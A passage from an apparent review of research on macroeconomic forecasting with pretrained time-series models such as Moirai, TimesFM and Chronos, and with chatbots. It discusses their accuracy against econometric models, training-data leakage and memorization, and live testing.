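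*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024; revised August 2026) tests six models on FRED-MD, all pretrained on time series rather than chatbots. Only three were competitive with a simple autoregression: Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos.

These three were about as accurate as Bayesian VARs and factor models, or slightly worse. They did very well on a few series but occasionally produced unreasonable forecasts, whereas the econometric models' gains were more stable. Training the three further on the macroeconomic data did not significantly improve them. Occasional bad forecasts are still a problem more than a decade after Kock and Teräsvirta had to filter theirs, though Carriero and colleagues don't describe any as extreme as the earlier explosive forecasts.

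The comparison does not isolate the effect of the forecasting strategy, because the models also differ in size, training data and inputs, any of which could explain a difference in accuracy. The factor model is direct, with a separate regression for each horizon. A small neural network with twelve lags is recursive, using its earlier forecasts as inputs for later ones. Among the pretrained models, Chronos and TimesFM do the same.

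A more serious problem is that test outcomes can leak into training data. The documented training data for three of the pretrained models, including Moirai, contain many of the target series. Even slight memorization would be enough to distort a comparison. If a model's output gives 90 percent weight to a forecast made without the outcome and 10 percent to the memorized outcome, its errors shrink by 10 percent, which is as large as many of the gains in this literature. Carriero and colleagues found that the pretrained models did relatively better after the start of the pandemic, but they caution that the training data include that period.

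Leaving the test series out of the training data would not fully solve the problem, because a model trained on European inflation in 2022 still has some information about US inflation in 2022. To prevent this, all the training data must end before the forecast date, but developers rarely provide a version of their model for each date. The training method behind the later *MACROCAST* model, described earlier, addresses this.

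Memorization also complicates one of the paper's most promising results. At short horizons, the errors of the pretrained and econometric models were nearly uncorrelated, and a hybrid of the two gave the most accurate and robust forecasts. Low correlation is useful when combining forecasts, but it is surprising here because forecasts made on the same day without knowledge of the outcomes miss the same future shocks, which should make their errors positively correlated. One possible explanation is that the pretrained models had memorized outcomes from their training data and so did not miss those shocks. However, a model that had memorized the outcomes well should have clearly beaten the econometric models, and on average none did.

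The same concern applies to chatbots that forecast from a written prompt. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) notes that Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici used this method to forecast US inflation about as accurately as professional forecasters and Federal Reserve staff. However, the outcomes were plausibly in the models' training data. The 2026 paper's own test avoids this problem by collecting each forecast before the official figure comes out.

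Live testing works well for estimates of the current month or quarter, because the outcome is known within weeks. It is much slower at the longer horizons where the choice between recursive and direct forecasts matters most. A live test of twelve-month inflation forecasts that began in January 2027 would have its first outcome in early 2028 and only one more non-overlapping outcome each year after that.
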